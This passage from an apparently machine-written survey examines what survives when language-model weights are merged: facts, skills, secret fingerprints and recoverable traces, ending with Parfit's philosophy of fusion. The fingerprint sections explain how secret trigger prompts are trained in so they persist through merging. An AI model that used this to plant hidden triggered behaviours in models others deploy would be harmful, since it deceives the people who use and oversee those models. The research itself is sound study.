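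| Memory model | Qwen2.5-32B asks | Gemini 3 Flash asks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.35% | 26.62% |
| Best merge of the two parents | 15.81% | 34.47% |
| Joint training on both halves | 26.85% | 53.58% |

The merge kept 49% of the joint model's advantage in the first case and 29% in the second. That is far more than the averages of three adapters kept on FinQA, although both methods are plain weight merging. The number of parents is one likely reason. Another may be the huge number of training questions, which gives each parent many chances to learn a fact in different wordings. It may also help that the asking model can try more than one question.

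The 15.81% is somewhat inflated because it is the best of fourteen merges, all scored on the test questions. That merge used TIES and kept 30% of each update's entries. The worst merge scored 7.85%. The two simplest methods scored 11.60% and 12.74%, recovering 29% and 34% of the joint model's advantage. Quek and colleagues describe both as adding the updates at a scale of 1, which would make them the same merge, so the gap between their scores comes from either noise or an unstated difference in scale.

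They also claim that the merged model still beats every retrieval system they tested on these books. This is true with Gemini, but with Qwen, two of the retrieval systems scored 20.59% and 21.39%, well above the merged model.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, worked with adapters from a hypernetwork, a network trained to turn a document into a LoRA adapter in a single step. The hypernetwork first converts the document into an intermediate code and then converts the code into weights. Their method uses a small trained network to combine the codes of several documents, then produces one adapter from the result. Unlike plain weight merging, it needs its own training and works only for adapters from the same hypernetwork. They also ran ordinary merges for comparison. The table shows word-overlap scores, out of 100, for two hypernetworks, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, on closed-book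 questions about Wikipedia passages.

| | Two passages | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doc-to-LoRA** (unmerged adapters: 66.8) | | | |
| Updates added in full | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 |
| Updates averaged, then compressed | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Trained combiner | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| **SHINE** (unmerged adapters: 56.8) | | | |
| Updates added in full | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Updates averaged, then compressed | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
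| Trained combiner | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

The trained combiner scores highest in every column, but its score keeps falling as passages are added. On Doc-to-LoRA with two passages, it beats the compressed average by only 2.2 points, and the intervals overlap. These tables include no score for the base model without an adapter, so they don't show how much of the remaining score comes from memory. At ten passages, many methods score between 15 and 25, and some of that may come from the base model's guesses.

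The results of adding the updates in full fit the earlier arithmetic for shared content. SHINE's adapters are very similar, with a mean cosine of 0.888, compared with 0.001 to 0.025 for adapters fine-tuned on the same passages in the usual way. Adding five of them multiplies whatever they share by nearly five, and the model stops giving usable answers, but averaging them avoids this.

For Doc-to-LoRA with two passages, the exact average of the updates scored 24.1, while its compressed version, which keeps only the strongest directions, scored 48.5. Compression may have removed directions that interfered, but the gap could also come from an implementation mistake, so the result needs checking. For SHINE, the exact and compressed versions scored almost the same (44.3 and 44.6), and the scaling error in the Wikipedia experiment shows that an implementation mistake can easily produce a gap like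 this.

The evidence on merging two parents is therefore mixed. Averaging kept most of the score for pairs of Wikipedia passages from SHINE, and adding or trimming the updates kept roughly a third to a half of the joint model's advantage for books. In the experiment on separately learned facts, averaging kept about a fifth of what the parents could recall. The studies agree much more closely that merging more than a few parents loses most of what a single document added.

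### Episodes

Pulici, Rakotonirina, Quek, Yang and their colleagues all trained their models on documents about other people and things, so none of these experiments tests an agent's memory of its own past. Such a test could start with two copies of an assistant that work in different hospitals for a month. An engineer would train each copy on the log of its own conversations and actions, average the two copies, and ask the merged model what happened on a certain day, in what order, and with whom.

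The closest material is in LongHealth, whose patient records run to about 11,700 tokens each and describe a series of events. Some questions are about the order in which those events happened. With five retrieved passages, the averaged adapters kept 36% of the correct adapter's advantage. That figure combines all question types, so it doesn't show whether the merged model could still put events in order. The books and film scripts that Quek and colleagues used also contain many connected events, but the results have the same limitation.

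An episode should be harder for a merged model to retain than a single fact because, as with a verbatim passage, the model has to retain all its parts. The difference may be smaller than for a string of digits, since recalling one detail of an episode can help a model recall the next.

A merged model might also mix up its parents' episodes. Logs from two copies of the same assistant would share a format, vocabulary and speaker, and differ mainly in names, dates and outcomes. The invented biographies used by Liu and colleagues were alike in the same way, and each parent's update changed the answers to the other parents' questions almost as much as the answers to its own. After a merge, the assistant that met Mrs Hale in one hospital might place her in the other, and a test that counted only correct answers would record this as ordinary forgetting.

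## How well skills survive when released models are merged

Merging became popular because merged models scored well on benchmarks, which mostly test skills. "Skills survive" can mean that a merged model keeps an ability all its parents have, or one that only a single parent learned. The margin arithmetic predicts that shared abilities will survive, and that the survival of a single parent's ability will depend on the number of parents and the size of the gain.

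### The results that made merging popular

*Model soups* tested abilities that all the parents had. The parents were copies of one pretrained image model, fine-tuned on the same task with different training settings. One merged model set a record in 2022 with 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification. All the parents had learned from the same pictures, so they had little unshared knowledge for the merge to lose.

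Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as reading house numbers and recognizing cars, then merged the resulting models by adding their weight updates together. Merging two models gave about 99% of the separate parents' accuracy, and merging all eight gave about 91%. But these figures include whatever CLIP could already do before fine-tuning.

### Larger models and more parents

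Later studies moved to large language models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merges of Google's PaLM-2 models, which ranged from 1 to 64 billion weights. Each parent learned one of eight kinds of task, such as summarization or closed-book question answering. Some parents started from the plain pretrained model and others from an instruction-tuned version, which had already learned to follow written instructions on other tasks. The table shows the merged model's score divided by the parents' scores, for models with 8 billion weights merged by task arithmetic.

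| Base model | Two parents | Eight parents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Larger merged models generally kept more of their parents' scores. With instruction-tuned models of 64 billion weights, plain averaging did about as well as TIES and the other merging methods.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning disentangles the weights, so that updates interfere less. The table doesn't establish this, because an instruction-tuned base model can already do more of each task before merging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction-tuned base scores 0.80 of what a parent scores and the pretrained base scores 0.10. The eight-parent merges, at 0.86 and 0.39, would then have kept 30% and 32% of the parents' advantage over their base. The gap between the merges could therefore come entirely from the base models. The task-level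 experiment of Rahamim and colleagues had the same weakness.

Averaging over tasks can also hide a loss of memorized facts. Only one of the eight kinds of task, closed-book questions, mainly tests recall of facts. If the merged model scored zero on it and 0.98 on each of the other seven, the average would still be 0.86.

The tests on new tasks are better evidence because Yadav and colleagues compared the merged models with the base model on them. No parent had been trained on these tasks, yet merges of the largest pretrained models beat the base model by about 30%. Merges of more than six of the larger instruction-tuned parents also beat joint training. The parents must have learned something that applies across tasks, such as how to work out what kind of answer is needed and give it in the right form. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a general skill that survives a merge of eight parents.

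Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to 10,866 merges of up to nine parents. The parents were copies of Qwen2.5, an openly released model family, that had trained on different fields of mathematics, science and programming. For a given model size, the average loss with k parents was close to

loss = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where L∞, A and b are fitted constants. The loss fell as parents were added, and five or six of the nine gave about 90% of the total improvement. Larger models had a lower loss throughout. With nine parents, it fell from 0.739 at half a billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion.

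Their explanation for the formula is the dilution argument applied to skills. The average of k updates is the mean update μ plus a remainder whose variance shrinks as 1/k. If H is the curvature of the loss and Σ the spread of the updates, a second-order approximation gives

A = ½ Tr(HΣ)

when the shares sum to one. The loss therefore falls because the differences between parents cancel, leaving the mean update. A hospital's penicillin note would be one of those differences.

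The falling loss does not measure how much of each parent's skill remains, because Wang and colleagues averaged over different choices of parents for each number of parents merged. With one parent, the average loss on algebra comes mostly from models trained on something else, while with nine the algebra parent is always included. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, wrote all the solutions in the training data, so some of what the parents share may be its style. On ordinary benchmarks, scores rose until about three parents and then levelled off.

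### Lost answers behind a steady average

A benchmark score can stay the same while the model forgets some answers and learns others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare two models question by question. They count the questions that only the first model answers correctly (forgetting) and those that only the second answers correctly (backward transfer).

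Some of these changes are only luck, because the tests are multiple-choice. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If the two models have accuracies a and b, the expected share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first factor is the share of questions that the first model guessed correctly, and the second is the share that the second model got wrong. With four options and 70% accuracy for both models, the product is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, which is subtracted from the raw count.

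The correction doesn't account for all the noise. The models chose their words partly at random, so the same model could answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Harmon and colleagues think further training had hardly changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, but it showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. The noise could be greater in smaller models.

They used this method on merges of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on large amounts of code. The next table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, adjusted for guessing. The last two columns are for models merged by weighted averaging, with mixing weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

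| Kind of question | First parent | Second parent | Merge, 0.2 | Merge, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 51.9% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 31.0% |
| Mathematics | 44.9% | 58.9% | 45.0% | 39.9% |
| General knowledge | 56.4% | 52.5% | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Liberal arts | 67.6% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| Science and technology | 52.0% | 54.3% | 51.4% | 52.3% |

The parents' identities are uncertain. Harmon and colleagues label the first parent as the base model and the second as Coder, but nearly all the parents' category scores match those they report elsewhere for Coder and its instruction-tuned version. The mixing weight is the first parent's share, so by their labels the 0.2 merge is 20% base model and 80% Coder.

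In the 0.8 merge, the general knowledge score rose from the first parent's 56.4% to 58.2%, but this average hides losses. The merged model gained correct answers on 9.2% of the questions and lost them on 8.1%, about one in seven of those the first parent had answered correctly. The gains don't make up for the losses in uses such as medicine, where the questions may concern different patients.

The merge results also go against the idea that skills survive and facts are lost. The 0.8 merge answered at least as many general knowledge and liberal arts questions correctly as either parent, but it did far worse than both at logic. This contradicts the rule Zaman and colleagues proposed, that a merged model scores between its parents. General knowledge may have survived because both parents had the same knowledge from pretraining, so merging did not dilute it. The logic questions also required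 written reasoning, which gives a model many chances to go wrong. For models without instruction tuning, Harmon and colleagues tested liberal arts without written reasoning.

Merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. Compared with the first parent, the 0.2 merge lost 6.1% of all the questions and gained 4.8%. If the labels are right, that is slightly less forgetting than in Coder, which lost 7.6% compared with the base model. But the merge lost 9.5% compared with the second parent. Slerp, which interpolates between the parents along an arc instead of a straight line, lost more in every case, between 12% and 15%. The two methods give almost the same weights when the parents' weights point in nearly the same direction, so the gap between their results could mean that the parents' weights pointed in quite different directions, or that something went wrong in the merge.

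Merging two other pairs of models gave opposite results on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. Each pair consisted of Qwen2.5-Instruct and a model trained on worked reasoning. With OpenThinker, the better merge answered 67.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 66.1% and 60.0% for its parents. With OpenThinker3, both parents answered about two-thirds correctly, but the merges answered only 25% and 32% correctly. These merges repeated words and phrases and often gave no final answer. The facts may still have been in their weights, but the test could not detect them when the models didn't finish an answer.

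Harmon and colleagues give two possible reasons for the failures. First, they merged only two models, whereas earlier studies often merged eight or more. The results of Yadav and colleagues support this explanation for new tasks, where adding parents often helped, but not for the parents' own tasks, where scores fell. Second, the parents' weights may have drifted further apart than is usual in merging research. Harmon and colleagues did not measure these distances, but measuring them for the two OpenThinker merges would be a simple test of this explanation.

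### Merging public adapters

Public LoRA adapters may not match their descriptions. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), Aharon, Glazer and Aharon check before merging whether an adapter comes from the right version of the base model and whether its update is large enough to have an effect. They rejected two public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because one was almost empty and the other came from Llama-3 instead of Llama-3.1.

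Including adapters made for a different version of the model raised the measured interference by about 10 percentage points, because an update computed for one set of weights may not suit another. Checking only an adapter's size would often miss this mismatch. Two of four adapters for Mistral-7B came from an earlier version of the model, and both were of normal size. The same could happen if hospital B had trained its copy on an older release than hospital A.

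Aharon and colleagues then merged the four Llama adapters that passed, which covered mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. A naive merge scored 10.5 points lower than the unmerged base model on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 18.3 points lower on HumanEval (programming problems). The error from faulty adapters is therefore about as large as the real loss in mathematics. With task arithmetic at a scale of 0.5, the merged model scored within one standard error of the base model.

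That result is weak evidence that the adapters' skills survived, because a merge that erased every adapter would match the base model's scores exactly.

The losses may not come from interference between parents either. The mathematics update has a size of 16.6, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 for the other three. If the updates are roughly orthogonal, the mathematics adapter makes up about 98% of the squared size of their sum, so the merged update is nearly the mathematics update alone. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the best scales and allowed negative values, they found −0.5 for the mathematics adapter. Subtracting half of it worked better than adding it, so this adapter may harm the base model by itself. Testing each adapter alone would separate that harm from interference.

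It is harder to choose adapters carefully when nobody knows how they were made. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that public repositories often document their adapters poorly, and that adaptive merging runs into several difficulties with these varied collections.

### How distance limits the survival of skills

In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) measured the drift that Harmon and colleagues only suspected, though in a different setting. They fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a small chat model, to recommend products by generating item codes. Within 2,000 training steps, its average score on eight language benchmarks had fallen to about 0.15, the level of a model with no language ability. They then mixed the fine-tuned model with the original in various proportions. No mixture did well at both language and recommendations, even though each parent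 had one of the skills in full.

In a training run that averaged the model with the original every 1,000 steps, saved versions further from the original had lower language scores. Verma and colleagues measured distance as the share of weights that had changed sign. This correlation comes from one run, so other changes during training could explain it, but it agrees with Song and Zheng's distance bound.

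To address this, Verma and colleagues limit how far the model moves from the original during training. Whenever it moves too far, they average its weights with the original's, which halves the straight-line distance between them. The resulting model kept much of both skills. As in federated learning, training continues after each average, so this result doesn't show that a single merge of finished models would work.

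Skills therefore survive merging under fairly narrow conditions. The best evidence is for general abilities that every parent gained from a common base model, such as the document adapters' reading skill or PaLM-2's ability to handle new tasks, which survived merges of eight or more parents. A skill that only one parent learned can do well in a merge of two, but it tends to weaken as parents are added. After long or unusual training, even two parents can be too different to merge well. Two hospitals that had each briefly trained the same released model could expect the merged model to keep their letter-writing skill, but they would need to give the base model the same test to find out whether their training had contributed to that skill.

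## Traces of one parent that remain in the merged weights

When a merged model fails a question that one parent could answer, its weights may still hold part of what that parent learned. In the linear model they always do, because averaging divides a gain by N, which never reduces it to zero. Researchers have looked for these traces by planting secret responses in one parent and by searching the weights and probabilities for content that a model no longer produces.

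### Model fingerprints

A fingerprint is a secret prompt-and-answer pair that an owner trains into a model to prove later where a copy came from. Suppose hospital A trains its copy of a model to answer a string of nonsense words with "hedgehog". If a company's model gives the same answer, it almost certainly contains A's weights. Another hospital's copy might answer a question about A's patients from general skill or by luck, but it would hardly ever answer the nonsense words with "hedgehog". In *MergePrint*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) found that seven models not trained on their fingerprints never gave the secret answers.

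In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) put an existing kind of mark, the Instructional Fingerprint, into a Llama-2 chat model and merged it with a mathematics model from the same base. In *DNF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained several models to reply "I AM A LIVE" to requests in Shakespearean English that also contained a certain kind of wording. Some of their test prompts were new to the model, so this mark is partly a rule. The table shows how often the marks still worked, by the marked parent's share of the merge.

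| Marked parent's share | Cong, averaged | Cong, TIES | Xu, Mistral, averaged | Xu, Mistral, TIES | Xu, Llama-3, averaged | Xu, Llama-3, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% | 97% | 99% | 87% | 97% |
| 40% | 38% | 100% | 66% | 94% | 1% | 90% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 78% |
| 20% | 0% | 88% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 62% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 8% |

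Both papers call their averaged merges task arithmetic, but these merges are weighted averages because the parents' shares sum to one. Cong and colleagues used only eight secret prompts, so their 75% is six out of eight.

The sharp drops under averaging look like the threshold in the margin arithmetic. If the marked parent has a share α, the margin is αg − d, where g is the gain and d is the gap, so the answer changes when α falls below d/g. In the Llama-3 model, most prompts stopped working as the marked parent's share fell from 50% to 40%, which would put their gain at 2 to 2.5 times their gap.

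Under TIES, the marks survive at much smaller shares, probably because TIES does not dilute a large change that only one parent made. Xu and colleagues also tested a third model, Falcon3, in which the fingerprint worked every time under TIES, even at a share of 10%.

Merging removes some planted behaviours but not others. Cong and colleagues also tested a watermark that makes a model output identifying text at full numerical precision but not when its weights are rounded to eight bits. The watermark never appeared in 200 tests of an equal average of the parent models. Its training keeps every weight change small enough to disappear in the rounding, which may leave the watermark too weak to survive averaging. It did survive when they combined TIES with DARE at equal shares, but that merged model could do almost nothing else.

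### Why fingerprints outlast ordinary facts

Averaging the parents' weights equally kept 75% to 97% of these fingerprints, whereas the averaged model in *In-Cell Learning* recalled only 20.5% of its two parents' facts. The difference comes largely from how the owners choose and train the fingerprints.

Yamabe and colleagues prepare a fingerprint for merging in advance. They can't know which models someone will merge with theirs, so they use the base model as a stand-in and form

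θ_test = θ₀ + 0.1(θ_A − θ₀)

They then adjust θ_A until this diluted model gives the secret answer. In the linear model, the gain must be more than ten times the gap, which ordinary training does not require.

They also narrow the gap beforehand by searching for a prompt to which their model is already inclined to give the answer. The resulting prompt is about 174 characters of near-gibberish. To keep the base model from becoming too likely to give the answer as well, the search stops when that model's loss on the answer reaches 3.5, or a probability of about 3% per token. After that, training the mark into their model took only 18 steps.

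The resulting fingerprints worked even when the marked model made up just 10% of a merge. When two models with different fingerprints were merged with a third in equal shares, both fingerprints worked every time. Fingerprints usually survived in equal merges of up to seven models, but under TIES one disappeared when the seventh model, Swallow-7B, was added. When Yamabe and colleagues replaced the 0.1 in training with larger values, the fingerprints failed at small shares. This is good evidence that the fingerprints survive because of the extra strength, rather than anything special about secret prompts.

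Longer answers also survive merging less often, because they give the model more chances to go wrong, as with a memorized passage. In an equal merge, single-word answers worked every time, ten-word sentences 66% of the time and 20-digit numbers 53% of the time. Random strings of letters and digits never worked, but Yamabe and colleagues think these were too hard to train in the first place. One parent can also carry several fingerprints. Of twenty single-word fingerprints in the same model, seventeen worked at least 96% of the time after an equal merge.

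Most fingerprint methods train a model to give the same answer to many secret prompts, which reinforces a single response and gives fingerprints a further advantage over facts. The prompts are also unlike anything the other parent has learned, so that parent's update probably does little to disturb the response. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that rare triggers are less entangled with a model's general behaviour.

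A method called HashChain lacks both advantages. It uses ordinary questions and gives each one its own arbitrary answer, so its fingerprints most resemble a collection of facts, such as facts about patients. They are also among the first to disappear in a merge. They had largely vanished from the Mistral model by the time the models were averaged equally, and under TIES they were mostly gone when the marked model's share was 60%. *CTCC* (2025) found them ineffective even when the marked model made up 80% of the merge.

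### Disagreements between the fingerprint tests

The Instructional Fingerprint did well in the tests by Cong and colleagues, but Yamabe and colleagues found that it nearly disappeared when the marked model made up 50% or less of the merge. In one equal merge it worked 6% of the time, compared with 75% in the earlier tests. Both teams merged the same two models, but in the merge with the 6% result, the mathematics model carried the mark instead of the chat model. The tests also differed in ways that could let a weakened mark pass the first and fail the second. Cong and colleagues counted a response if it contained the secret word anywhere, while Yamabe and colleagues required the response to begin with the secret word and sampled the response's words partly at random.

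The older methods also do less well on newer models. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on three models, giving the marked model either an equal share of the merge or 20%. On Qwen3-8B, none of the five scored above 4.1% after any merge. The method from *CTCC* scored at least 99% on Llama3-8B but zero on Qwen3-8B, where it had reached only 62% before merging. Whether a fingerprint survives therefore depends on the model as well as the mixing share.

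Hong and colleagues propose a mark that is more like a set of facts. They take 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers, and edit one layer so that the model switches to the other answer on about half of them. The 192 answers encode an eight-letter word. They could still read the word after every merge they tested.

A perfect score doesn't mean that every edited answer survived, because the code can correct some errors. It divides the answers into 24 groups of eight and can correct up to eight groups with wrong answers or fill in up to sixteen unusable groups. If errors fall at random, about ten wrong answers or 25 unusable answers would reach the limit. Most of the roughly 96 planted answers must have survived, unless the failures clustered in a few groups.

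This is the best evidence among the fingerprint studies that many separate answers from one parent can survive together. But these answers are easier to preserve than hospital records. Each question has only two expected answers, the edit favors every planted answer over the alternative by a fixed margin, and at least some of the merges used TIES. The base model could also easily have given the planted answers, but it might never have produced a particular patient's name or dose.

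### Recovering content that the model no longer recalls

So far, a trace has counted only if the merged model can recall it, meaning that the model produces it from its weights when given only a prompt. A model that fails at recall could still pass either of two other tests. Content is recoverable if someone can get it back with outside help, such as another set of weights, a stored list of which weights to use, or many tries. Faster relearning means that a model needs less training to learn something again than a similar model needs to learn it for the first time.

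How much is recoverable depends on the help allowed. After an equal average of two parents, hospital B can take its own copy and calculate

θ_A = 2θ_avg − θ_B

This recovers all of A's copy, apart from rounding errors, including notes that the averaged model can't recall. A privacy officer who tested only the averaged model could therefore miss a complete leak to the other hospital. The recovery doesn't show that the averaged model remembers all those notes, since half of the calculation comes from B's weights.

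Having the base model helps less. Subtracting it from the average leaves half the sum of the parents' updates, and doubling that gives the sum. This undoes the dilution of each update but not the interference between them. Experiments described earlier in effect tested this on merged models. In *In-Cell Learning*, adding two parents' updates gave three times the recall of averaging them, and Sugawara and Okada's merge of edited copies also regained many edits with a larger scaling factor. Many of the answers that averaging seemed to erase could therefore be recovered by changing only that factor.

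A mask marks which parts of the merged update to keep, with a 1 or 0 for each weight. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) stores a mask for each parent and uses it to recover that parent's performance from the merged weights. Suppose the updates to four weights are (3, 0, 0, 1) for A and (0, 2, 0, −1) for B. Their sum is (3, 2, 0, 0). The mask (1, 0, 0, 0) removes B's change and leaves (3, 0, 0, 0), most of A's update. No mask can recover A's change to the fourth weight, because B's change cancelled it.

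It is hard to tell how much of the recovered performance comes from the weights and how much from the mask. A mask for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 16.8 million bits, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for the same matrix, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes about 1 million. The mask is thus sixteen times the size of the adapter and could hold everything the adapter learned. For a fully fine-tuned copy with 16-bit weights, by contrast, the mask is only a sixteenth of the size of the weights.

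A mask could even produce A's answer from an update that has nothing to do with A. Suppose B's update changes 10,000 weights, and each change moves the margin on A's question up or down by 0.001 at random. These effects mostly cancel, so the full update moves the margin by a few tenths at most. A mask that keeps only the changes that help would raise the margin by about 5, enough to recall any of the facts in the earlier table of margins. The information about A's patient would then come entirely from the choice of which changes to keep.

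A mask made by comparing the parents' updates doesn't necessarily contain parent A's answers, but two controls would help to rule this out. One is to apply the same procedure to a merge that doesn't include A. If A's answers still come back, they were in the mask. The other is to make the mask using half of A's facts and test it on the other half, whose answers it can't have stored individually.

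*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge-editing experiment by Holmov and colleagues, who found that masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of the edits they had not used to make the mask. The original answers must have remained in the network while the edits overrode them. The experiment did not merge separately trained parents, and the recovered answers came from the base model, so it doesn't show that a mask can recover one parent's facts from averaged weights.

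### A raised likelihood without a correct answer

A merged model's probabilities can show a trace of one parent without any change to the weights. For example, the averaged GPT-2 models still had a likelihood ratio of 0.66 against the base model on one parent's articles. O'Neill and colleagues looked for a similar trace of single facts, but their evidence comes from a model that learned the facts one after another, not from merging separately trained parents.

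In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was taught twenty invented facts, such as the melting behaviour of a made-up metal. For each fact, a new LoRA adapter was trained and added to the weights before training began on the next fact. Some runs used one repeated statement per fact, and others used 24 varied examples. After all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples.

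They then looked at facts from the repeated-statement runs for which the model failed every question. There were 54 such cases across three runs. They measured the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact, and calculated how much of the gain from training remained:

share = (final − original) / (just after training − original)

The merged model kept a median of 69% of the increase in log-probability from training. If training had raised a sentence's log-probability by 10, keeping 69% of that increase would leave the sentence about a thousand times as probable as in the original model. Yet the merged model couldn't answer any questions about the fact.

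The wrong answers help explain this, because in 69% of them the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. So a later fact can replace an earlier one in the model's answer even if the probability of the earlier statement stays well above its starting point. The threshold model predicts something similar for merges.

In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised retention of the first by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact had no clear effect. This suggests that whether hospital A's facts survive a merge may depend on how hospital B trained its copy. The evidence is indirect, because in sequential training each update starts from weights that already contain the earlier updates. The varied examples also produced smaller weight changes, which could account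 for some of the benefit.

The 69% figure lacks a necessary control. All twenty facts were invented statements of a similar kind, so learning the later ones may have made any such statement more probable. Measuring invented facts that the model never learned would show how much of the gain is specific to each fact. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that they used only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers.

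### Relearning and reawakened memory

Further training can sometimes bring back text that a model had seemed unable to produce. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned commercial language models only on Haruki Murakami's novels, training them to expand plot summaries into full passages. The models reproduced long stretches of books by more than thirty other writers, with single runs of over 460 words. Training on machine-written stories had little effect, so practice at the task doesn't explain the result. The text must have been in the weights from the original training. The study didn't involve merging, and its training aimed to restore recall of other books, not to measure how quickly a model relearns the same one.

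Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, claims that merging itself can bring back suppressed behaviour. Zou combined an adapter trained on medical text with one trained to follow instructions, and reports that the model began to write out its reasoning even when told not to. But the headline increase of 3 to 15 times compares the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, so it does not measure the effect of combining them.

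Recall is by far the best tested of the three on merged models. Some experiments have tested recoverability by rescaling updates or applying masks, but their results depend on how much help the tester supplies. The merging experiments described so far do not measure faster relearning. Federated averaging comes closest because each round trains the averaged model again, but the extra training alone could explain a higher score after several rounds.

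A direct test would take facts that A's copy knew but the merged model can't recall, and train two models on them: the merged model and a same-sized merge of siblings that never saw A's records. If the first merge reached the same score in fewer steps, A's training would have left something useful in its weights. Training the first merge on only half of the forgotten facts and testing it on the other half would show whether relearning some facts restores the rest.

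## What it takes for one mind to continue two

The fusion condition requires the resulting mind to be psychologically continuous with each original. Philosophers worked out its terms for people, and those terms need defining before anyone applies them to merged networks.

### Parfit's fusion case

The standard example comes from Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971). While two people, here called Anna and Ben, are unconscious, their bodies grow into one. One person then wakes up.

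In Parfit's account, the fused person can remember living both Anna's life and Ben's, and none of these memories "need be lost". But Anna and Ben have different traits, desires and intentions, and the fused person can't keep them all. Compatible ones can coexist, so if Anna likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and Ben likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the fused person has both tastes and both plans. Incompatible ones cancel out if they are equally strong, and otherwise the stronger one becomes weaker. If Anna hates red hair and always votes Labour, while Ben loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the fused person doesn't care about red hair and is a floating voter. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives almost the same example, with a love of Wagner in place of the dislike of red hair.

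Both versions assume that the fused person *could* keep all the memories, and neither includes an argument that a real fusion would preserve them. In an analogy from the 1971 paper, Parfit imagines being able to disconnect the two halves of his brain during a maths exam, work on a different calculation with each half, and then reconnect them. He would suddenly seem to remember doing both. This makes it easier to imagine one person with two sets of memories, but the two halves belonged to one brain and had been apart only briefly, whereas Anna's and Ben's brains have developed separately all their lives.

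*Reasons and Persons* also contains a fusion in which some memories are lost. In a series of cases that Parfit calls the Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace more and more of his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at the age of 30. After a few replacements, he has lost some memories, gained some apparent memories of Garbo's life and started to enjoy acting. Near the far end, only a few of his own memories and habits are left. Parfit later describes the middle cases as artificial fusion, because the resulting person is about equally connected to him and to Garbo. Fusion therefore doesn't require keeping every memory, even though one fusion story includes it.

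Some philosophers doubt the fusion story itself. Parfit (1987) reports Gillett's objection that fusion is hard even to imagine, and defends such cases as a way to find out what people believe about themselves. Schechtman objects that a memory gets part of its content from the rest of a person's psychology, so it loses some of that content when it moves into a different mind. Anna's memory of a Labour victory, for example, might not be the same memory in a floating voter. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that amnesia and multiple personality disorder cast doubt on this view, and that a memory's content depends instead on the person's relations to the surrounding world. If Schechtman is right, a fusion that compromises character can't leave all the memories intact.

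### Remembering someone else's life

People ordinarily say that someone can remember only their own experiences. On that usage, it would be wrong to say that the fused person remembers Anna's wedding without first deciding whether the fused person is Anna. Parfit avoids this with the idea of quasi-memory, which he takes from Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*. A person quasi-remembers an experience if

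1. they have a belief about a past experience that seems to them like a memory,
2. someone did have such an experience, and
3. the belief depends on that experience in the same way that a memory does.

Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. Intentions can be broadened in the same way into quasi-intentions, which one person can form and another can carry out. For example, Anna can go to sleep quasi-intending that the fused person will visit Venice.

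Locke explained personal identity by memory, and Bishop Butler objected that this is circular because memory already presupposes identity. The definition of quasi-memory is meant to answer that objection, but McDowell argues that a similar one still applies to the newer accounts. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) replies to McDowell.

A quasi-memory feels like a memory of something that happened to oneself. Someone who knew that some of their quasi-memories came from other people would therefore have to ask whether each one was of a real experience and, if so, whose. The definition doesn't require the fused person to answer the second question correctly. Parfit thinks people can usefully treat quasi-memories as their own only because the remembered observations trace single, separate paths through space and time. After one fusion there are only two paths, so the fused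 person could often tell from the places and people in a memory whether it came from Anna or Ben.

### Connectedness and continuity

A quasi-memory links a person directly to an earlier experience. Direct links also hold between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief, desire or trait. Parfit calls the holding of such links psychological connectedness. It comes in degrees, since there may be thousands of links or only one. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of *strong* connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being 20, but she is continuous with her younger self if enough links connect each day to the next.

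Parfit thinks nobody can plausibly define precisely how many direct links are enough for strong connectedness. He suggests that connectedness is strong if the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.

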